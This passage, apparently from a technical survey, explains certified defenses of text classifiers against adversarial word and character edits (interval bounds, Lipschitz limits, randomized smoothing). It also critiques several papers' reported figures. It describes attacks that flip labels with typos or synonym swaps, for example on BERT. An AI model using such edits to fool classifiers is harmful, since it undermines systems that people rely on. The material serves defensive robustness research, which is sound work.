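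This shape contains every combination of up to *δ* edits. If two edits shift the vectors *x* by *d*₁ and *d*₂, the text with both is *x* + *d*₁ + *d*₂, which is the average of *x* + 2*d*₁ and *x* + 2*d*₂. The program computes the first layer's intervals by putting every corner of the simplex through that layer and taking the smallest and largest results. It uses the ordinary rules for later layers. In the one-word example, this method would give the exact range of scores, 0.4 to 1.1, instead of 0.4 to 1.2. The training objective is the same as before, except that Huang and colleagues attach *κ* to the ordinary loss and lower it from 1 to 0.25.

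They tested CNNs with a single convolutional layer on SST, the film-review sentences from which SST-2 comes, and on AG News. The attacker could replace a word with a synonym or a character with a particular neighbor on the keyboard, making at most three edits on SST and two on AG News. These limits left few enough versions of each text to check them all, although one SST sentence had 1,436,026, so they could measure robust accuracy exactly, which is rarely possible. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under the HotFlip attack, and exact robust accuracy, in percent.

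| Test | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | Adversarial, with HotFlip | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| SST, synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News, typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

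Adversarial training was the best defense against typos on SST when judged by HotFlip alone, with 74.9% accuracy. Exhaustive checking found a successful alteration for most of the sentences that had withstood HotFlip, which lowered accuracy to 25.8%. Some of the alterations HotFlip missed were as small as changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which flipped the label from negative to positive.

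The synonym results were much closer. No SST sentence had more than 5,136 synonym-swapped versions, and adversarial training lost only about two points when every version was tested. IBP did another two points better but lost more than three points of clean accuracy. The case for IBP is therefore strongest when the attacker has many more options than a search can cover.

### Why intervals loosen with depth

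An interval records the range of one number but not how that number varies with others. Suppose a layer takes two numbers *a* and *b* and outputs *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. If the next layer does the same to these outputs, the results are 2*a* and 2*b*, which lie between −2 and 2 when *a* and *b* lie between −1 and 1. IBP gives both intermediate numbers the range −2 to 2, and so gives the results the range −4 to 4. This is twice as wide as it should be, because the intervals do not record that *a* + *b* can equal 2 only when *a* − *b* is 0. Each further pair of such layers doubles that factor, so ten pairs would make the range about a thousand times too wide.

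Recurrent networks have the same problem as a text gets longer, because each word adds another step of computation. This may be why the LSTM had the lowest certified accuracy on IMDB. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example of a two-number memory that shrinks by about 15% at every step, so any disturbance soon fades. The memory's IBP box still keeps growing, at a rate that approaches 20% per step. In the LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler relative of the LSTM) that Xie and Alanwar trained, the boxes reached their full width after a few dozen tokens.

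How loose the bounds become depends on the design of the network's memory. Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence itself adds no looseness in Mamba and minGRU, two newer recurrent designs. Both multiply each number in memory by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on the input, then add a new term. IBP can still loosen the bounds when it computes the factors and the new terms.

Shapes more flexible than boxes can also fail after a few layers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)*, a layer-by-layer method using such shapes certified 12.5% of the test queries at layer 2 of a four-layer transformer and none at layer 3. Treating all the earlier layers as one approximately linear function recovered the lost certificates. However, this second method estimated its approximation error from 30 sampled points, which is weaker evidence than a bound that holds everywhere.

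### Linear bounds for small transformers

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) keeps some of the information that intervals lose. The method bounds each number in the network from above and below by linear functions of the input vectors. If the same input raises two numbers, the increases can cancel when one number is subtracted from the other, as they do in the real network.

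Attention is the hardest part, because it multiplies two quantities that can both change. Suppose *p* lies between ℓ_p and *u*_p, and *q* between ℓ_q and *u*_q. The product (*p* − ℓ_p)(*q* − ℓ_q) cannot be negative, and neither can (*p* − ℓ_p)(*u*_q − *q*). Multiplying these out gives a linear bound on each side:

ℓ_q*p* + ℓ_p*q* − ℓ_pℓ_q ≤ *pq* ≤ *u*_q*p* + ℓ_p*q* − ℓ_p*u*_q

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch in the ordinary way. They computed how far a single word's vector could move in any direction without changing the label. For comparison, they searched the whole vocabulary for the nearest word that would change the label. The table gives average distances for ten Yelp reviews of at most 32 words.

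| Layers | Proved safe by IBP | Proved safe by linear bounds | Nearest word that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The second layer cut the distance that IBP could prove safe by a factor of about 1,400, and the third cut it by another factor of about 300. These networks had no IBP training, which would have narrowed the intervals. Linear bounds proved a far larger distance safe, but it also shrank with depth, from 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word to 7%. Shi and colleagues left out BERT and other large pre-trained models because they were "too challenging to be tightly verified with the current technologies". Even in the small models, they removed the part of each layer that rescales numbers by their variance, to tighten the bounds.

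Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) extended the method to somewhat deeper models in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. They point out that each product has a second pair of linear bounds, which touch the true surface along its other edges. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, and likewise for the lower bounds. Their slower method adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. On six-layer transformers, it proved distances up to 3.6 times as large as Shi and colleagues' method did, and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT, up to about 2.7 times as large. For the six-layer SST model, the average time per problem rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

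These proofs still cover only one word at a time. They are also hard to compare with certified accuracy because they cover a ball around a word's vector rather than a list of synonyms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words.

In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) report that IBP with a CNN certified 68.6% of IMDB reviews and 83.8% of Yelp reviews, but they list IBP with BERT as "N.A." The rules for linear layers, products and softmax do apply to BERT, but according to Zhao and colleagues, the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too wide to use. In their own system, they apply IBP only to a shallow CNN in front of BERT and rely on voting over randomly altered copies for the rest. SAFER, another voting method in the comparison, does not use intervals.

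### Words outside the synonym set

A certificate from Jia and colleagues covers every combination of the listed synonyms and nothing else. If the list for "film" contains "movie" and "picture" but not "flick", the proof does not cover an attack that uses "flick". *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP (2025)* objects that most certified defenses assume access to the attacker's synonym set, although nothing restricts an attacker to it. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) repeat the objection in *S-GBT*, which limits how fast the output can change.

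Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 have no listed synonyms. A model can rely on these words without weakening its certificates, because the proof treats them as fixed. Words outside the vocabulary have no synonym lists either. Jia and colleagues saw that models could rely on those words in the same way, so they made the IMDB models delete them before classifying a review. An attacker can therefore remove "terrible" from the input by misspelling it, and the certificate does not cover that.

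The proof also doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Xie and Alanwar have extended IBP to one narrow kind of added text. For recurrent models such as minGRU, their certificates can cover any number of copies of a given passage placed before the document, even if the attacker alters each copy differently. On one task, small minGRU-type models trained for this purpose kept more than 80% clean accuracy, and the certificates covered nearly as many documents with the added passages as without them.

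A proof that covers the whole vocabulary needs no synonym list. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, used linear bounds on small CNNs and LSTMs to compute how far a word's vector could move without changing the label. For a CNN with simple, task-specific embeddings, this distance was larger than the entire embedding space on some IMDB reviews, so no replacement for that word could change the label, even one that was ungrammatical or not a synonym. The guarantee held only for some texts and for one replaced word, and the experiments used at most the first 100 words of a review.

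## Proofs by limiting how fast the output can change

Another kind of proof uses the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. This limit holds for all texts, whereas interval bound propagation (IBP) has to compute new ranges for each one.

Let the margin *m* be the score of the predicted label minus the score of its closest rival, and suppose that one edit can change this difference by at most *G*. After *k* edits the margin is still at least *m* − *kG*, so the label cannot change within

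⌊*m* / *G*⌋ edits

where the brackets mean rounding down. With *m* = 2.6 and *G* = 1, the margin is at least 1.6 after one edit and at least 0.6 after two. A third edit could bring it to −0.4 and flip the label, so the certificate covers two edits. (If *m* is an exact multiple of *G*, the last edit could produce a tie.) When there are several rival labels, the program repeats the division for each and keeps the smallest result. All of this takes one ordinary pass through the network.

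Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable. A classifier can get a certificate for a text it confidently mislabels, which is why certified accuracy counts only texts labeled correctly. They also distinguish being certifiable from being robust. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, its certificates cover only tiny changes.

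Finding a small *G* is difficult. A network is a chain of layers, and the simplest limit for the whole network is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together return their input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would cover only a quarter of the distance that the true constant allows. Brau and colleagues conclude that, beyond knowing the theorem, developers have to build networks with a known constant and train them to produce large margins.

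### Counting character edits inside a network

Most work of this kind deals with images that all have the same number of pixels, whereas texts vary in length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes the Levenshtein distance as a suitable alternative for text. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For example, "film" is one edit from "films" and five from "movie".

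*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses this distance in a method called LipsLev, which certifies convolutional classifiers that read single characters. The Levenshtein distance applies only at the input, because the first layer turns the characters into a sequence of vectors. LipsLev therefore measures later changes with the ERP distance, which a 2004 paper on databases introduced. The ERP distance is the lowest total distance between paired vectors across all ways of aligning two sequences, where zeros can be inserted into either sequence.

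Comparing the sequences (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2) position by position, with a zero added to the end of the shorter one, gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Putting the zero in the middle instead pairs 3 with 3, 1 with 0 and 2 with 2, which gives 1. So deleting an element adds only that element's size to the total, even though everything after it has moved. If each character is represented by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the size of a vector is its largest entry, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

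Abad Rocamora and colleagues then follow one edit through the network:

1. The edit changes the sequence of character vectors by at most *M*(*E*). This is either the length of the longest character vector, for an insertion or deletion, or the largest distance between two of them, for a replacement, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer multiplies the change by at most *M*(*K*), the sum of how much each position in the filter's window can lengthen a vector. The ReLU that follows never enlarges a change.
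3. The network adds up the features from all positions. The sum changes by no more than the ERP distance between the sequences.
4. The last layer compares labels *a* and *b* using the weights *w*_a and *w*_b, which multiplies the change by at most ‖*w*_a − *w*_b‖.

For *l* convolutional layers, this gives

*G* = ‖*w*_a − *w*_b‖ · *M*(*K*₁) · … · *M*(*K*_l) · *M*(*E*)

With one convolutional layer and factors of 0.5, 3 and 2, *G* is 3, and a margin of 2.6 certifies nothing.

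LipsLev divides each layer by its constant during training, so *G* can never exceed 1 and training can lower the loss only by finding margins that are large under that restriction. Dividing the layers of a finished network would not help, because the margin would shrink by the same factor as *G*. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding *G* to the loss as a penalty. On SST-2 film-review sentences, a weak penalty left *G* at 37.7 and the certified accuracy at zero, while a strong one produced models that gave nearly every sentence the same label.

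### How much two edits are worth

The experiments tested networks with one convolutional layer on AG News, SST-2, IMDB and Fake-News, a collection of articles to be classified as reliable or unreliable. For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also measure robust accuracy exactly by checking every altered text. For two edits, they ran an attack called Charmer. For each dataset, the table uses whichever of three ways of measuring vector length gave the highest certified accuracy at one edit. All figures are percentages.

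| Dataset | Clean | Exact, one edit | Certified, one edit | Under attack, two edits | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

On AG News, 62% of the texts were safe against every possible single edit, but the certificates covered only 39%. The other 23 points were safe but uncertified because *G* is pessimistic. The gap is probably wider at two edits, where Charmer's figure was 46.47%, more than three times the certified 13.93%. Charmer came within 0.2 points of the exact figure at one edit, so its figure for two edits is likely close as well.

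LipsLev's great advantage is speed. It took 0.0097 seconds to compute a certificate for an AG News text, about 3,000 times faster than the 29 seconds needed to check every one-edit version. The longest text had 85,686 such versions. The paper's abstract gives a speedup of four orders of magnitude, which fits the other two ways of measuring length. With two edits, there are billions of versions, and the exhaustive check ran out of time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also adapted IBP to insertions and deletions, but it was as slow as the exhaustive check and worked only for one edit. IBP certified 29.10% on AG News with the same model. On SST-2 and IMDB, it certified more than LipsLev did, with best results of 33.94% and 61.50%.

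Restricting the network also made it much less accurate. It scored 66.6% on held-out SST-2 sentences, while a comparable unrestricted network scored 87.2%.

A classifier that always chose the most common of the four AG News topics would have a certified accuracy of at least 25% for any number of edits. LipsLev's certified accuracy is above that at one edit but well below it at two. Always choosing the most common label would give 55.7% on SST-2 and at least 50% on IMDB, which has two labels, and LipsLev is below both figures even at one edit.

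Fake-News is the exception. The 75.33% comes from only 50 articles, but a run on 1,000 gave a similar 76.0% at two edits, then 56.3% at three and 4.3% at ten. Long texts seem easier to certify. On AG News, the texts that LipsLev certified averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The network's design probably also helps, because it adds up features over all positions, which lets the margin grow with the length of the text without increasing the effect of one edit.

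A guarantee against two character edits would be useful for short texts, since two well-chosen typos were enough to fool BERT on most of the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues tested. It is also demanding in one respect, because it covers edits that change the meaning, such as turning "now" into "not". But few attackers are limited to two edits. Jones and colleagues allowed one in every word, and replacing "film" with "movie" takes five. LipsLev is unusual in covering insertions at all, but inserting even a two-letter word and its space takes three edits.

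Both clean and certified accuracy fell when Abad Rocamora and colleagues increased the number of convolutional layers from one to four. Their formula does not cover transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Tokenizers are another obstacle, because changing one character can regroup its neighbors into different tokens.

### A separate limit for every input number

A single constant treats all parts of the input alike, although a network may react strongly to one coordinate of a word vector and hardly at all to another. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* replaces the constant with a table of limits, the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM). Its entry *M*ᵢⱼ is at least as large as the slope of output *i* with respect to input number *j*, anywhere in the input space:

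|∂*F*ᵢ/∂*x*ⱼ| ≤ *M*ᵢⱼ for every *x*

If a word swap changes the input numbers by *δ*, output *i* can then change only by

|*F*ᵢ(*x* + *δ*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ|*δ*ⱼ|

Suppose an output has limits of 2 and 0.1 for two input numbers, and a swap changes those numbers by 0.1 and 0.5. The output changes by at most 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Applying the larger limit to both numbers would give a bound of 1.2.

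For a CNN, the limits can be computed directly from the filter weights. An LSTM takes more work because the program has to compute the possible range of each gate. Training adds the sum of all the limits to the ordinary loss, so the network learns to classify text while keeping its output less sensitive to changes in the input. On IMDB, this lowered the sum for a CNN from about 10,475 to 4,010. One training pass through the data took 25 seconds for an LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for IBP training.

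Bouri and colleagues later added a penalty on curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. In their method, the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT), *T*ᵢⱼₖ is an upper limit on the second derivative of output *i* with respect to input numbers *j* and *k*. Their inequality is

|*F*ᵢ(*x* + *δ*) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ|*δ*ⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ *T*ᵢⱼₖ|*δ*ⱼ||*δ*ₖ|

and the training loss is

*L* = *L*_classification + *β* · Σ *M*ᵢⱼ + *γ* · Σ *T*ᵢⱼₖ

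where *β* and *γ* set the weights of the two penalties.

The inequality is correct, but it is weaker than the one it extends. *M* already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is enough by itself and adding the second can only loosen the limit. With one input number, *M* = 2, *T* = 4 and a change of 0.1, the older inequality gives a limit of 0.2 and the newer one gives 0.22. Curvature would help if the first sum used the actual slope at the given text instead of *M*. If that slope were 0.5, the limit would be 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. As it stands, any benefit from S-GBT has to come from its effect on training.

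That effect depends on the network having curvature to reduce. Convolution is linear, the graph of ReLU is two straight lines joined at a corner, and max pooling picks the largest value, so a CNN made of these parts consists of flat pieces. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corners, where it does not exist, which leaves the curvature penalty nothing to lower. The network can still be unstable, because its slope can jump at a corner. For example, at an input of −0.1, ReLU has zero slope and zero curvature, but adding 0.3 raises its output from 0 to 0.2.

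Bouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, in their CNN. The curvature penalty still adds little to the slope penalty. Their formula for *T*ᵢⱼₖ multiplies the largest filter weight for input *j* by the largest for input *k* and by 0.77, the greatest curvature of tanh. The same weights determine *M*, so the curvature penalty, summed over all pairs of inputs, is essentially the square of the slope penalty. Its main effect is to penalize large weights more heavily. The LSTM formula is more complicated and does not reduce to this.

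### Accuracy under attack presented as certified accuracy

The introductions of the two papers present 84.3% for GBM on IMDB and 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers as certified figures. The results show that both are accuracies under PSO, an attack that improves a whole population of altered texts at once. They are therefore upper limits on robustness, whereas certified accuracies would be lower limits. Neither paper's main results report how many texts the inequality proves safe.

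Such a count would need a limit for the whole network, but the published bounds cover only part of it. For the CNN, they stop after the convolution and pooling layer. For the LSTM, they cover only the last step in each reading direction. A word swapped earlier in the text affects that step through the LSTM's running summary, and the bound doesn't limit how much the swap has already changed that summary.

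The GBM paper's most striking result has a similar gap. On 500 IMDB reviews, a BERT-based classifier trained with the penalty kept 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, close to its clean accuracy of 92.1%, while ordinary BERT kept 10.3%. According to the paper, BERT's parameters were frozen and training updated only the classifier on top of its embeddings, so the penalty could not reduce how much a synonym changes BERT's output. This makes such a large gain hard to explain, and a test with an attack designed for this classifier would be valuable.

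S-GBT's accuracies under attack also can't be compared directly with its clean accuracies, because Bouri and colleagues attack only texts that the model first classified correctly. This is why its CNN scores 79.4% on clean IMDB reviews but 92.3% under PSO. The reported "accuracy under attack" is 100% minus the attack success rate, and multiplying it by clean accuracy gives an estimate for all texts. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN has 63.3% clean accuracy and a reported 88.6% under the greedy PWWS attack, so the estimate is about 56%.

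The baselines in the same table appear to use the ordinary measure. The rows for standard training, IBP and three other defenses are identical to those in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (2022). For that paper, Yang, Wang and He attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, whether or not the model had classified them correctly. The GBM row matches the earlier GBM paper, which also describes a random sample. The next table puts the PWWS results on the same basis, in percent.

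| Model and dataset | S-GBT as printed | S-GBT, all texts | GBM, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 80.3 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| LSTM, IMDB | 86.1 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 88.6 | 56.1 | 66.2 |
| LSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 88.0 | 58.4 | 67.0 |

S-GBT leads by 4 to 22 points in the printed figures. After conversion it trails in all four rows, and the same reversal occurs under PSO and the genetic attack. S-GBT's lower clean accuracy explains part of this. For the CNN on Yahoo! Answers, it was 63.3%, compared with 72.8% for GBM. But it doesn't explain everything, because GBM still leads in 11 of the 12 comparisons when its figures are converted to S-GBT's measure instead. The estimates are rough, since each attack covered 1,000 texts and the samples differed, but sampling error of a point or two cannot explain gaps of ten points.

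The results also contain smaller inconsistencies. The table lists gains of 5.7 and 15.8 points for the CNN under PWWS, but the gains calculated from its rows are 4.0 and 22.4. In a separate test of different penalty weights, the CNN's best result on IMDB is 86.1%, while the main table has 80.3%.

The choice of baselines also makes both methods look better. The later papers reuse rows that Yang and colleagues compiled to test their own defense, FTML, but neither paper's table includes FTML itself. FTML adjusts the word vectors during training, pulling each word toward its synonyms and pushing it away from randomly chosen other words until they are a set distance apart. It offers no proof and adds little to the training time. Under PWWS, it kept 81.1% accuracy with a CNN on IMDB, above GBM's 76.3%, and on Yahoo! Answers the two methods were within about a point of each other. GBM did better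 under PSO, where its lead with an LSTM was 5.5 points on IMDB and less than a point on Yahoo! Answers.

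## Proofs by voting over randomly altered copies

Proofs based on intervals or Lipschitz constants follow a change through every layer, so they work best on networks that are small or specially built. Randomized smoothing needs only the labels that a network outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the network on each one, and returns the label with the most votes. If *f* is the original classifier and *Z* is a random copy of the text *x*, the vote share of label *c* is

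*p*_c(*x*) = P( *f*(*Z*) = *c* )

and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest share.

The proof depends on how the copies are made. When an attacker changes a few words, the altered text can still produce many of the same copies as the original. The network gives identical copies identical labels, so the attacker can't change those votes. If the correct label led by enough votes on the original text, the other copies are too few to overturn the result. This holds for any network, including BERT, for which IBP's ranges become too wide to use.

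### Voting over synonyms: SAFER

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, made the copies by replacing every word with a random choice from a list of related words. Suppose the lists for "good" and "decent" contain 100 words each and have 95 in common. The overlap is then 0.95. If the attacker changes several words, the overlaps multiply, because a copy counts as shared only if all its words are on both sets of lists. The share of votes that the attacker could change is therefore at most

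*q* = 1 − *o*₁ · *o*₂ · … · *o*_R

where *o*ᵢ is the smallest overlap between the list for word *i* and the list for any of its permitted synonyms, and *R* is the number of words the attacker may change. In the worst case, the correct label loses *q* and its closest rival gains *q*, so the proof succeeds if

*p*_correct − *p*_rival > 2*q*

Suppose the network labels 90% of the copies of a review positive and 10% negative. The lead is 0.8, so *q* must be below 0.4. If the attacker can change nine words with an overlap of 0.95 each, the product is 0.63 and *q* is 0.37. At least 53% of the votes stay positive, so the review is certified. With ten such words, *q* is just over 0.40 and the proof fails. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the network than the vote shares.

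A limit of nine words would be of little use for IMDB reviews, which average over 200 words, particularly since Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word. They solve this by building the lists from groups of words linked through chains of synonyms. If a group has at most 100 words, each word's list is the whole group. The overlap within such a group is 1, so swapping one of its words for another does not affect the vote. For words in larger groups, the list contains only the 100 closest members, and the overlap can be lower.

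Longer lists overlap more but also bring in words that are less closely related. Ye and colleagues measured this trade-off with a CNN on IMDB:

| Maximum list length | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews, compared with 79.74% for the IBP-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues. Most of this gain comes from BERT, since SAFER's lead with a CNN was only 1.4 points, which could be sampling error on 1,250 reviews. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified 24.92% with a CNN and IBP certified 14.00%, but always choosing the most common label would give at least 20%.

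### Noise in a learned representation: CISS

Zhao and colleagues add the randomness inside the network. In their system, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), a shallow CNN turns the text into a vector. The program makes many copies of this vector and adds normally distributed noise to each, and BERT classifies each noisy copy. The name comes from an argument that noise removes misleading associations between style and label, but the certificate does not depend on that argument.

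The certificate compares two distances:

1. IBP computes a box around the CNN's output, which gives an upper limit *D* on how far any permitted combination of synonyms can move the vector.
2. The vote gives a safe distance *R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the share of votes for the correct label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
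3. If *D* is no greater than *R*, no permitted substitution can change the label.

With *σ* = 1 and a 90% vote, *R* is about 1.28. A review passes if its synonyms can move the vector by at most 1.1, but not if they can move it by 1.5.

Zhao and colleagues train the CNN and BERT together by minimizing

*L* = *L*_classification + *γ* · max(0, *D* − *R* + *m*)

The second term is positive unless the safe distance exceeds the reachable distance by at least *m*. Training can lower this term by moving synonyms closer together in the CNN's output or by making BERT more consistent under noise. Such training makes the exact amount of noise unimportant. On Yelp reviews, certified accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 90.5% as *σ* rose from 0.5 to 4.

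### Why the IMDB figures differ

CISS certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Its IMDB figure is about 11 points below the one in the SAFER paper, yet Zhao and colleagues found CISS more robust than SAFER. The two papers give different figures even for the same methods:

| Method | IMDB, SAFER paper | IMDB, CISS paper | Yelp, CISS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 79.74% | 68.60% | 83.81% |
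| SAFER with BERT | 87.35% | 69.20% | 80.63% |
| CISS with BERT | – | 76.45% | 90.58% |

The results differ mainly because the attackers' synonym lists differ. Ye and colleagues allowed only words whose vectors had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.8. Zhao and colleagues used the larger list from Jia and colleagues, without the language-model filter that removes unlikely sentences. Jia and colleagues applied that filter in their own test, which probably helps explain why they certified 74.2% with IBP. The accuracies of 87.35% against the smaller list and 76.45% against the larger one therefore don't show which defense is better.

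The larger list is especially bad for SAFER because its chains of synonyms link thousands of words, including "good" and "bad", so SAFER has to use lists that overlap too little or include many unrelated words. Zhao and colleagues report that increasing SAFER's noise to gain robustness reduced its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%. In Ye and colleagues' test, lengthening the lists from 20 to 100 words lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

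*Text-CRS* compared the two methods again, building the synonym sets much as Ye and colleagues had, and found the opposite ranking. At its best noise level, SAFER certified 92.0% on AG News and 86.4% on IMDB, while CISS certified 86.8% and 84.8%. The IMDB gap is within sampling error for 500 texts, but the AG News gap is larger. So SAFER seems a reasonable choice for short, strict synonym lists, and CISS for broad ones.

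### Hiding words: RanMASK

SAFER and CISS both require the defender to know which synonyms the attacker may use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed this requirement with RanMASK, which replaces randomly chosen words with the blank marker that BERT learns to fill in during its original training. If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it is identical to the original text with the same words hidden, even if the attacker used misspellings or antonyms.

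For a text of *h* words, of which *k* stay visible and *d* have changed, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An AG News text averages 43 words, and hiding 90% of them leaves four. If the attacker changes four words, Δ is 0.33, so a 90% vote cannot fall below 57%. With five changed words, Δ is 0.40 and the vote could fall to just under 50%, so the proof fails.

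Zeng and colleagues tighten the bound by noting that the attacker can only take away correct votes. They multiply Δ by *β*, the share of correct votes among the original text's copies that show at least one of the targeted words. In practice, they set *β* to the overall share of correct votes. In the example, the loss from five changed words becomes 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, which leaves 54%, enough for a certificate.

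This step makes the certificate an estimate rather than a proof. Zeng and colleagues checked it by averaging over randomly chosen words, but an attacker chooses the words that matter most. If "love" is the only emotional word in a review, nearly all the copies that show it will be labeled positive, so *β* for that word will be higher than the share among all copies. Setting *β* to 1 would restore the proof but certify somewhat fewer changes.

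The table shows clean accuracy with RoBERTa and the largest number of changed words for which at least half the texts had a certificate.

| Words hidden | AG News, accuracy | AG News, changed words | SST-2, accuracy | SST-2, changed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A news item usually contains many words that reveal its topic, so RoBERTa can often classify it from four of them. The sentiment of a short film review may depend on one or two words, and hiding 90% of the review usually hides them. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to models that rank documents.

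### Inserted, deleted and reordered words: Text-CRS

RanMASK compares texts position by position, so its guarantee does not cover an added or removed word, which shifts everything after it. *Text-CRS* handles such edits by treating a text as a set of word vectors plus an order, and uses a different kind of randomness for each type of edit:

- **Substitution.** It replaces words with random synonyms, choosing close synonyms more often than distant ones.
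- **Reordering.** It shuffles words within random groups.
- **Deletion.** It shuffles the whole text and blanks out random words.
- **Insertion.** It shuffles the whole text and adds normally distributed noise to the word vectors.

Shuffling the whole text makes word order irrelevant to the vote. Since the program also pads or cuts every text to a fixed length, inserting a word has the same effect as changing the vector in one slot, and the noise can mask a small enough change.

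Across three datasets and two models, *Text-CRS* reports an average certified accuracy of 90.2% at the best noise levels, close to the 91.2% clean accuracy of ordinary models. However, it reports the results behind this average without the size of edit the certificates cover, and its other results show certified accuracy falling as the edit grows. The guarantee against insertion is also narrow. At one certified distance, the BERT model could withstand about 53% of random insertions from among a word's five closest neighbors in the embedding space, but only 11% from among its closest 50. The guarantee would usually not cover an attack that adds an unrelated sentence.

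### The costs of voting

Nobody can classify every possible copy, so all these methods estimate the vote from a sample and allow for sampling error. SAFER used 5,000 copies per text and accepted a 1% chance of issuing a false certificate. In the earlier example with nine changeable words, the lead exceeds 2*q* by 0.06, which is more than the sampling-error allowance of about 0.046, so the review still passes. RanMASK accepted a 5% chance of error, and CISS and *Text-CRS* accepted 0.1%. At a 1% chance of error, a test on 1,000 texts could produce up to about ten false certificates on average.

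A certificate covers the vote over all possible copies, but a deployed classifier votes over only a sample of them. If an attack reduces the correct label's share of the full vote to 51%, a vote over 100 copies will often give the wrong answer even though the certificate is valid. Voting can also cause attack programs to miss attacks that would work, which inflates measured accuracy under attack but does not affect the certificates.

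Each copy needs its own pass through the network. CISS used 30,000 noisy copies per review and took about 12 hours to certify the 25,000 IMDB test reviews on one graphics processor. That is 1.7 seconds per review, compared with 0.005 seconds for the IBP certificates of Jia and colleagues. *Text-CRS* used 100,000 copies per text. Far fewer may be enough, since CISS still certified 75.25% of IMDB reviews with 300 copies and a 5% chance of error. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, also conclude that the number of copies can be cut by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little loss.

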